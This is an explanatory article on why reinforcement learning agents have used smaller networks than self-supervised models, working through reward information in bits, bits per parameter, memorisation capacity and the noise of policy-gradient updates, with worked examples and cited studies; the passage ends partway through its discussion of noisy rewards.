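# Why reinforcement learning has scaled less well than self-supervised learning: sparse feedback, parameter count and self-supervised reinforcement learning

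## What are reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning, and what does it mean for them to scale?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward next time. Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict part of its data from the rest, without human-written labels. RL produced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess by playing against themselves. Self-supervised learning on text produced large language models. Both methods usually train a neural network, a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The layers' adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights.

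Language and image models improved for years as engineers made them larger. Meanwhile, most reinforcement learning (RL) agents kept using networks of two to five layers, because larger ones improved performance little and sometimes reduced it. A common explanation is that rewards provide too little information to train many parameters. If so, agents with a richer training signal should benefit from larger networks. To assess this explanation, we need to define some terms and then specify exactly which quantity has lagged.

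### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent has to find its way through a small maze drawn on a grid, where the shortest route from entrance to exit takes 16 moves. The agent's state is the situation in which it has to choose, which here is the square it stands on. Its actions are the moves up, down, left and right. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For every square, it gives a probability for each of the four moves. In most current work, a neural network computes those probabilities.

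The move that enters the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. This reward is sparse, so an untrained agent moving at random can go through many episodes without any reward to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

Leaving sooner should count for more than leaving later, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, takes care of this. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by one factor of γ for every move that came before it:

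G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the 16-move route has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and a route two moves longer has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a tiny grid world to show what happens when γ is 0 or 1. At γ = 0, the agent has guidance only in the square beside the exit, since no other square is one move from a reward. At γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches the exit has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the short one.

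The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. If the agent always takes the shortest route, the square beside the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.99, and the entrance 0.86. The related Q-function gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state.

### Three ways to learn from a reward

A policy gradient method changes the policy directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm compares each return G with a baseline b, such as the batch average. Moves from better-than-average episodes become more likely and the others less likely. In symbols, each move changes the parameters θ in proportion to

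(G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ marks the direction in which a change of θ raises that log-probability fastest. The credit is crude. If the agent blundered into three dead ends and still got out faster than usual, the blunders become more likely too, and only a large number of episodes averages such errors away. Murphy names this high variance as the reason that the method can learn slowly.

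Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a value estimate, and does so after every move instead of waiting for the end of the episode. When the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm shifts its estimate V(s) part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the step size, and the bracketed term is the TD error. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that η is 0.5, and that the agent takes the same shortest route each time. Its first success raises the estimate for the last square to 0.5 and leaves every other estimate at zero. The second success raises the estimate for the square before it to about 0.25. The effect of the exit spreads back one square per success, so the estimate for the entrance first changes on the sixteenth success. Practitioners call this procedure bootstrapping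 because the target contains the learner's own estimate. With neural networks, it can diverge.

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor network chooses actions, and the critic network evaluates them, often by TD learning. If the critic's estimate is 0.90 for a fork in the maze and 0.92 for the square to its left, the TD error for turning left is 0.99 × 0.92 − 0.90, or about 0.01. The left turn came out slightly better than the critic's estimate, so the algorithm makes it slightly more likely. The actor therefore gets feedback on every move, long before the agent reaches the exit, but this feedback is only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

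### Next-token prediction, and what a bit is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and each position in the text yields a correction.

The size of the correction depends on the loss, which in this case has a meaning in information theory. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as the toss of a fair coin. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

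H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, since anyone can guess the result beforehand. (A reward that reports only success or failure is a coin of this kind, and carries at most one bit.)

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome using a model's probabilities, which may be wrong. If a model of a fair die gives the six a probability of one half and each other face one tenth, its cross-entropy is 2.93 bits. This is 0.35 bits more than the die's own entropy, and the excess measures the model's error. A language model's cross-entropy loss, which training lowers, is the same average taken over the tokens in a text. A token adds 1 bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of one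 in a thousand.

### Parameters, data and compute

Scaling a model means giving it more parameters, more training data or more compute, meaning arithmetic operations. For language models of the usual design, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) calculate compute for RL in a similar way, multiplying the operations per frame by the number of frames, where a frame is one observation of the environment.

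A language model trains on a fixed stock of text, while an RL agent generates its own data by acting, and that data changes as its policy changes. In a simulator the agent can always generate more, so researchers can use a thousand times more compute without adding any parameters.

A scaling law is a regular relation between these quantities and performance. In language models, cross-entropy loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. RL has no comparably smooth measure of performance. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game with a reward of 1 for each enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so a small gain in skill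 can produce a large jump in score. Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach it. Zheng and colleagues instead had agents compete on identical levels and computed their Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

By these measures, RL does follow scaling laws, and the best network size grows with the compute budget much as it does for language models. But Hilton and colleagues found that, for the same compute, the best RL network was consistently smaller than the best generative model, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The one exception was a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. They suspect the cause is the longer time horizon of RL tasks, but caution that differences in architecture may confound the comparison.

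### Where reinforcement learning lags

Networks in the two fields are usually compared by their number of layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical network for state-based reinforcement learning tasks at two to five layers. In these tasks, the agent receives a short list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, instead of a camera image. *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, D'Oleire Uquillas's plain-language account of the same work, adds that some networks had up to eight layers.

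Wang and colleagues contrast this with the "hundreds of layers" of the language model Llama 3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Whether that figure is right for Llama 3 depends on what counts as a layer. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the model with 8 billion parameters, 80 for the one with 70 billion and 126 for the one with 405 billion. These layers are transformer blocks, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) labels them, and each block contains several weight matrices. Wang and colleagues measure the depth of their own networks in single dense layers, each with one matrix. By that count, the largest Llama 3 model does have several hundred layers. Counted in blocks, the largest models have around a hundred layers and smaller ones have a few dozen.

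The gap is clearer in parameter counts. The baseline network in Wang and colleagues' experiments has four layers of 256 units each, or roughly a quarter of a million parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has more than a million times as many. Even the most ambitious game-playing agents of 2019 were small by this standard. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had 158 million. GPT-3, a language model from the following year, had 175 billion.

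Those agents, such as AlphaZero, did not lack compute. AlphaZero learns entirely from games against itself. It searches through possible future moves, guided by a network that estimates how good a position is and which moves to consider. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on the board game Hex, with boards from 3×3 to 9×9. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Elo rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size. DeepMind's original systems used enormous amounts of compute to play huge numbers of games, but kept the network modest in size.

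DeepMind may have made the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago and worked out the best network size for each training compute budget. DeepMind's networks were far smaller than this relationship would recommend. If it holds for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute. That is far from certain, because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. Smaller networks also choose their moves faster, which helps in timed games.

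Reinforcement learning therefore lags mainly in parameter count. This lag describes what researchers have usually achieved, and any explanation has to account for the exceptions. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, an agent with ten times the parameters of its opponent could expect to take about 88 per cent of the points if training ran long enough. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated their fitted laws to a run of 10¹⁹ operations on Craftax, a survival and exploration game, and scored 54.0 per cent, against a previous published best of 20.6. But the run used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier result. Its compute works out to about 74 million operations per frame, which in a dense network would correspond to about 12 million parameters. A language model trained with the same compute, at the customary 20 tokens per parameter, would have nearly 300 million.

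A third exception comes from agents that learn only from recorded experience, without exploring. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports large gains on a collection of many tasks as models grew from 32 million to 308 million parameters. The gains seemed to stop between 308 million and 736 million, but the largest model also trained with a smaller batch because of memory limits, which may partly explain the plateau.

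### Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

The largest networks that RL now trains are language models, which are pretrained to predict the next token in a vast body of text before RL begins. In the terms used for the maze, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is a whole answer. The reward may be 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, owe much of their ability to RL. Zheng and colleagues note that the success of these models revived interest in how RL scales.

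This order matches an older view that self-supervised learning should do most of the training of a large system and RL should only finish it. Wang and colleagues trace this view to a 2016 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. On that view, it hardly matters if a reward provides little information, because the network already knows a great deal by the time it receives the first one. An agent that starts from random weights has no such knowledge. Wang and colleagues proposed to help it gain that knowledge by merging the two kinds of learning into self-supervised RL, where the agent learns from its own experience, without a reward function or demonstrations. Their agents practise reaching states that the experimenters specify as goals, using networks of up to 1,024 layers.

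## How many bits of feedback does a reward carry?

At the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2016, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" that year.

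The proportions reflect how much information each kind of learning gives the machine. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun put pure RL at "a few bits for some samples", because the machine predicts only a single number that arrives once in a while. He put supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. A label that picks one of 1,000 image categories, for example, carries at most about 10 bits. He put predictive learning at millions of bits per sample, because the machine may have to predict every pixel in the next frame of a video. Even a small uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up more than 7 million bits.

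LeCun concluded from these figures that "the more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." This is an early form of the argument that sparse rewards keep RL networks small.

### Unreliable bits and extra cherries

The same slides describe these millions of bits as "unreliable". When wind moves a tree, the exact position of every leaf adds to the information in the next frame, but no model can learn to predict it. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) showed that a network that has to predict a single future predicts the average of all the possible ones, which is a blur.

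Text causes less trouble than video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. But text has unreliable bits too, such as a stranger's favourite colour, which is as much a matter of chance to a language model as the roll of a fair die.

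LeCun later recommended abandoning RL in favour of model-predictive control, in which a machine plans its actions with a learned model of the world (*Objective-Driven AI*, 2024). He kept RL for cases where a plan does not produce the predicted outcome and the machine has to adjust its model or its critic. One of his complaints was that RL needs many trials. His 2019 slides cite an agent that needed 18 million frames of Atari games, or 83 hours of play, to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed 10,000 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube.

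RL researchers replied that an agent can have many rewards. According to Synced, a group at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed it at NIPS 2017 and gave the example of hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. DeepMind had made a similar case shortly before LeCun's talk. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) observed that environments contain "a much wider variety of possible training signals" than the reward. The paper's agent, UNREAL, pursued additional rewards defined by the researchers. It also learned to predict the next reward from the last three frames, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

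The two sides disagreed less than their cake analogies suggest. LeCun's "few bits" describe pure RL, in which the agent learns from the reward alone. The agent in the maze also sees which square it has reached after each move, but a plain policy gradient doesn't train it to predict those squares. The calculations that follow cover only the information in the reward, so they apply to an agent only to the extent that it learns from the reward alone.

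### A label compared with a pass or a fail

Suppose a model has to fill in one missing token, only one token is right, and the model gives that token probability p. If the model answers by sampling a token from its own probabilities, p is also its pass rate, the chance that it succeeds on one attempt.

In self-supervised learning, the model sees the right token, which carries log₂(1/p) bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model produces a token and finds out only whether it was right. With probability p it passes, and the result carries log₂(1/p) bits. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the result carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. The average is the binary entropy:

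H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of about 1 in 100,000. The label carries 16.6 bits, while an attempt carries about 0.0002 bits on average. A successful attempt would carry the full 16.6 bits, but each failure rules out only one of the 100,000 tokens. The model would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Training is therefore erratic as well as slow, because most batches of attempts contain almost nothing to learn from, and the rare batch that contains a success produces a very large update.

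At low pass rates, the information per attempt grows almost in proportion to the pass rate. It is 0.0015 bits at 1 in 10,000, 0.011 at 1 in 1,000 and 0.08 at 1 in 100, and it peaks at 1 bit when the model passes half the time. How much this slows learning depends on how long the pass rate stays low. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of compute, a model that started at 1 in 100,000 would spend four fifths of its training below 10 per cent. No scaling law guarantees this, because the known laws for language models describe the loss, not the pass rate. Going from 90 to 99 per cent may well take as much compute as reaching 90 did.

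### Does reinforcement learning win above 50 per cent?

Above a pass rate of one half, a reward seems, by the two formulas, to carry more bits than the right label. At 0.9, the label carries log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, while the reward's formula, H(0.9), gives 0.47 bits. Some writers have concluded that RL is more informative than supervised learning for a model that is already good.

This is a mistake, because the first number is the surprise of a single event and the second is an average. The label carries 0.15 bits, its minimum, when it confirms what the model expected. A successful attempt also carries 0.15 bits. The average for RL is higher only because it includes the failures, which carry 3.3 bits each.

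A fair comparison averages over the labels as well. Let p now be the probability of the token that the model guesses, and assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. One time in ten, the label turns out to be some other token. The model then learns that its guess was wrong, as it would in RL, and also learns which token was right. On average, the label carries

H(p) + (1 − p) × H(other tokens)

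bits, where the last factor is the entropy of the choice among the remaining tokens. That term cannot be negative, so the label carries at least as much as the pass or fail. The two are equal if there are only two possible answers, because ruling out one then reveals the other.

The same conclusion follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Whether a guess passes can be worked out from the label and the guess, but the label can't be worked out from a failed guess unless only one alternative is left.

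| Pass rate | log₂(1/p), the surprise if the guess is right | Average from a pass or fail | Average from a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 9.3 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits | 2.1 bits |

The last column assumes that the other 99,999 tokens are all equally likely. In real text, a few alternatives usually take most of the remaining probability, so the label's lead at 0.5 and 0.9 would be smaller. The untrained model already gives every token equal probability, so averaging changes nothing there. The correction therefore removes only RL's supposed advantage at high pass rates and leaves the large gap at low pass rates unchanged.

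### Bits per token in language models

The attempts discussed so far have been one token long, but when developers use RL to train a language model to reason, each attempt runs to thousands of tokens and the reward comes at the end. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how this affects the information per token.

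For pretraining, Ord started from the roughly 16 bits needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once a model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits of uncertainty remain. As it learns to use context, this falls to about 3 bits, where he thinks it stays for most of training.

For RL, Ord estimated the feedback per token from the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers. The first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. With one pass-or-fail reward per answer, the model receives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord also considered software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time. He guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens on each, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits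 per token, which is at least 30,000 times as much as RL provides on the mathematics problems and at least 3 million times as much as it provides on the software tasks.

These figures are the best case for RL, because they assume a pass rate of 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, an episode carries at most 0.08 bits. The information also doesn't simply add up when a model tries the same question several times. Suppose the question has a single right answer and eight attempts produce eight different answers. Either one of the eight is right or none is, which makes nine possible results, so the eight attempts together carry at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

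A reward can change billions of weights at once even though it carries so little information. In a policy gradient, the update is the factor (G − b) multiplied by a direction that contains one number for every weight. The algorithm can compute that direction from the model and its answer, without the reward. The reward determines only whether the weights move forwards or backwards along that direction, and how far.

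### Why fewer bits need not mean less learning

All of these numbers are upper limits. Ord points out that a model may not absorb all the available information, so a higher limit for pretraining does not prove that a model learns more from pretraining. He still expects a gap this large to matter in practice, though more for the breadth of a model's abilities than for its skill at the tasks it is trained on.

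An unpredictable reward can also be uninformative. Suppose the exit of the maze has a faulty door that opens half the time, regardless of what the agent does. An agent that always finds the exit then has a pass rate of 50 per cent, and the entropy of its reward is one bit, but the reward carries no information about which moves were good.

Human judgements can fail in the same way. Many developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models what happens when the people choosing do not look closely. If they overlook the difference that matters and have no other preference, they choose at random, so their choice has the highest possible entropy but carries no information about which answer is better. When attention is low, the information grows with the square of attention, so half the attention yields a quarter of the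 information. A split vote may therefore mean that the two answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

Bits also differ in how useful they are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing the best of eight trained models conveys at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But this does not limit how much better the chosen model is, since a single bit is enough to pick a perfect candidate over a poor one. Ord similarly argues that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment in pretraining data is of very little use, however many bits it takes to predict.

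*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats information in RL as a means to reward, so the agent has to weigh the benefit of information against what it takes to get it. In one of the paper's examples, each action tosses one of several biased coins. Suppose that heads earns a reward and the agent already knows of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Learning whether another coin lands heads two or three times in ten would give the agent information, but wouldn't help it earn more reward.

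Their account also suggests that the number of bits per episode matters less when data is plentiful. Data is often the bottleneck in the real world, but in a simulator, according to Lu and colleagues, the bottleneck is the model's capacity and the available compute. Getting only a few bits per episode then means that an agent needs many episodes to learn, but it sets no final limit on learning. An agent that gets one bit per game can still collect 20 million bits from 20 million games, the number of games LeCun cites for ELF OpenGo, a Go program trained by self-play.

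### How to get more from an episode

A single pass-or-fail result at the end of an episode carries at most one bit of feedback. Designers can raise this limit by changing the reward.

The most direct way to get more bits from an episode is to reward every step. If the agent in the maze found out after each of its 16 moves whether it had come closer to the exit, one episode could carry up to 16 bits. It would carry fewer if the agent could already predict some of the answers. A critic's feedback on each move makes better use of information the agent has already collected, but adds none from outside.

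Partial credit also raises the number of bits a reward can carry. If a program runs ten tests on a piece of code and reports how many passed, there are 11 possible scores, so the reward can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A report of which tests passed could carry up to 10 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

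In games, the amount of feedback depends on the opponent. A beginner who beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets about 0.011 bits per game. Against a copy of itself, the same beginner wins about half the time and gets a full bit, nearly 90 times as much. The copy improves along with the player, so the win rate stays near 50 per cent throughout training. This is one reason self-play has worked so well. But a game of Go can run to 200 moves or more, and one bit is little feedback for that many moves.

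AlphaZero gets much more than that out of a game because it learns from more than the result. In each position, the network that guides its search gives every legal move a probability. The share of the search that goes to each move then provides a second set of probabilities, usually better than the first. Training moves the network's probabilities towards this second set with a cross-entropy loss, much as a language model learns from text. A separate output learns to predict the winner.

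Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network's cross-entropy is then 0.27 bits higher than if it matched the search. Corrections of this size in 200 positions would add up to 53 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from the result of the game. LeCun's 2019 slides propose a similar scheme for machines that plan, in which optimisation finds a good sequence of actions and the actor is then trained to reproduce it.

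These bits differ somewhat from the bits in a label. The outcome of the search follows from the rules of the game and the network's own weights, both of which the program has before it starts. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would therefore learn nothing new from the search. The search helps AlphaZero because the network cannot do that much calculation in a single pass. A count of bits that ignores computation will underestimate how much such an agent can learn.

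AlphaZero therefore belongs with the densely trained systems, even though it learns by RL. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, extra parameters greatly improved AlphaZero agents, which have a training target for every move. One would expect this result if sparse feedback keeps other RL networks from benefiting as much from extra parameters.

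## Why would few bits per parameter keep larger networks from helping?

The number of bits in a reward limits what an agent can learn from it. To explain why networks stayed small, the argument also needs a claim about what parameters do with those bits. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. A reward gives an agent few bits of feedback.
2. A network stores only what its training signal supplies.
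3. Beyond some size, extra parameters therefore have nothing to store, and their updates are mostly noise.

Wang and colleagues write that in RL "the ratio of feedback to parameters is very small". The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares the network to a cave and the reward to a trickle of water, so "increasing the size of the cave will buy you nothing." The post makes this argument only about parameters. More compute and more episodes were crucial to agents such as AlphaZero because they provided more feedback in total.

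### Working out the ratio

Wang and colleagues trained their agents without rewards for 100 million to 400 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent with the same budget that learned only from a pass or fail at the end of each episode would complete 100,000 episodes in 100 million steps and receive at most 100,000 bits. A network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million weights, so this is at most 0.05 bits per weight, or 0.2 with 400 million steps.

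A more detailed reward would raise the ratio somewhat. If the agent were told how many of the 1,000 steps it had spent near its goal, there would be 1,001 possible scores. Each episode could then carry about 10 bits, and the shorter run could supply 0.5 bits per weight.

Language models get many bits per parameter. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At 3 bits per token, that makes 30 bits per parameter.

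| System | Feedback | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 4 layers of 256 units | 100,000 bits | 260,000 | 0.4 |
| Agent with 32 layers | 100,000 bits | 2.1 million | 0.05 |
| Agent with 1,024 layers | 100,000 bits | 67 million | 0.0015 |
| GPT-4 (estimated) | 30 trillion bits | 1 trillion | 30 |

### How much can a weight store?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small GPT-style models on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a trained model that can encode one of its training sequences in fewer than 704 bits must have memorised part of it. As the researchers added sequences to the training set, the total memorised rose and then levelled off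 at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other measurements give different figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports 3.95 bits per parameter, measured with a similar method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers that memorised random labels. Morris and colleagues cite older work that put the limit for single-layer networks at 2 bits. None of these figures comes from the multi-layer dense networks that most RL agents use. But the 32-layer agent's 0.05 bits are far below all of them, and GPT-4's 30 bits are far above.

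Most of the bits in a 32-bit weight do not store anything about the training data. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Ord had assumed about 30 bits per weight, close to the full 32, and was surprised at how closely this matched the training signal. With the measured figure instead, GPT-4's training text supplied about eight times as much information as its weights could hold, so a larger model would have had more to store.

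The reward-only agent has the opposite problem, too few bits to fill its network. At 3.6 bits per weight, its 100,000 bits would fit into about 28,000 weights, and even the four-layer network has nine times that many. Taken literally, the argument implies that RL networks of the usual size are already much too large. Storage alone therefore cannot explain why researchers settled on two to five layers instead of even smaller networks.

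### Does the reward supply everything an agent stores?

The limit on what a reward can teach depends on how informative the reward is, as the maze with the faulty door showed. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, give a formal measure of this, the mutual information between the policy's parameters θ and the episode's total reward R:

I(R; θ) = H(R) − H(R | θ)

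The first term is the entropy of the reward over many different policies, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the policy is known. Among policies that always reach the faulty door, both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. Furuta and colleagues estimated the measure by running randomly chosen policies without training them. A variant based only on whether an episode was optimal correlated more closely with RL algorithms' scores on benchmark tasks than the alternatives they tried did. Informative rewards seem to make a task easier, but this does not show that a larger network wouldn't help on a hard one.

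Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether a network stores only what its training signal supplies. They froze a small language model's weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. The second was GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, and here the only training signal was a pass or fail for each answer the model produced. Some training questions asked for a secret the model could not work out, such as a random two-digit code.

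Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers the model produced per code during training were right. On three-digit addition, where the model was usually right from the start, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, compared with about 193 for supervised fine-tuning. The 57 bits came from 48,000 attempts, well within the limit of one bit per attempt.

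These results support the claim about storage, but they also show how little storage a task may need. The adapter had 2.2 million weights, enough for more than 4 million bits at the rates Tan and colleagues measured elsewhere. Both methods raised accuracy on addition from 77 per cent to about 94 while storing a few hundred bits or fewer about particular examples. (This count leaves out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.)

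An agent can also learn from things other than the reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that if an environment has n states and m actions, and nothing is known about where each action leads, finding out which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, however sparse.

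For 25 states and four actions, that makes 50 bits. An agent that learned only from one pass or fail per episode would need at least 50 episodes to collect them. But TD learning also uses observations of where each move leads. Once some of the value estimates are informative, even a move that earns no reward can teach the network something about the layout of a maze, so the agent can get more than one bit from an episode.

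### Networks with more weights than bits

A strong objection to the ratio argument is that a larger network has helped in supervised learning at an equally low ratio. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, has about 60 million weights and trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. Each label supplied at most about 10 bits, so together they supplied at most about 13 million bits, or 0.2 per weight, the same ratio as for the 32-layer agent after 400 million steps. Yet ResNet-152 classified new photographs more accurately than ResNet-50, which has less than half as many weights.

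Spare capacity is a risk because a network can use it to memorise its examples one by one. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models predicted unseen text worst when the training set held about as much information as the model could store, and predictions improved quickly once the training set held more. One theory is that a model without room for every example has to learn patterns that many examples share. But classifiers such as ResNet-152 show that a network with plenty of room can also learn shared patterns, so we can't tell from bits per parameter alone whether a larger network will do better or worse.

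Extra parameters can also help without storing much themselves. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter of about 197,000 weights to a frozen network with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. When they added a single trainable parameter that multiplied all the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per weight, an increase of nearly 500,000 bits in total.

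Additional layers might do something similar by letting a network compute things that a shallow one cannot, such as the length of the path around a wall to the exit. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience, and the deep one did better when that experience covered the environment well. Both had the same feedback, so the deep network must have made better use of it.

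### Noisy updates at low pass rates

A sparse reward also makes each update noisy, which is a separate problem from giving the network too little information to store. Policy gradient methods compute a change to the weights from each attempt and average these changes over a batch. For a language model, each change is a sum of thousands of terms, one per token, and most of them have nothing to do with the reward, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out. The irrelevant terms tend to cancel out over many attempts, but the number of attempts needed depends on the pass rate.

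Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no baseline, so only successes change the weights. With a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and a batch of 1,000 attempts, about 37 per cent of batches contain no success and leave the weights unchanged. Another 37 per cent contain exactly one success, and the update makes everything in that attempt more likely, including parts irrelevant to the success.

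*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) derives a limit from this. Pick any direction in which the weights could move, and let Z be the push from one attempt along it. Z is zero for every failure, so at a pass rate of p:

mean of Z = p × (mean of Z among successes)

mean of Z² = p × (mean of Z² among successes)

The paper defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the mean of Z divided by the square root of the mean of Z². The first contains a factor of p, the pass rate, and the second a factor of √p, so the ratio is √p times a number that cannot exceed 1. It is therefore at most 0.1 at a pass rate of 1 per cent and 0.01 at 1 in 10,000. Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by about √N, so for the signal to match the noise, a batch needs at least about 100 attempts in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

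Subtracting a baseline lets failures move the weights too, but if every attempt at a question fails, the average reward is also zero, and so is the update. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two language models try 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times each. The model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on about 34 per cent of the problems, and the one with 7 billion on about 26 per cent. They also prove an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio that falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. However, according to a notice on the preprint, the researchers are investigating an issue that may change its results.

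Unreliable rewards make the updates even noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio for a group of G attempts is at most √G times the ratio of the rewards' spread to their noise.

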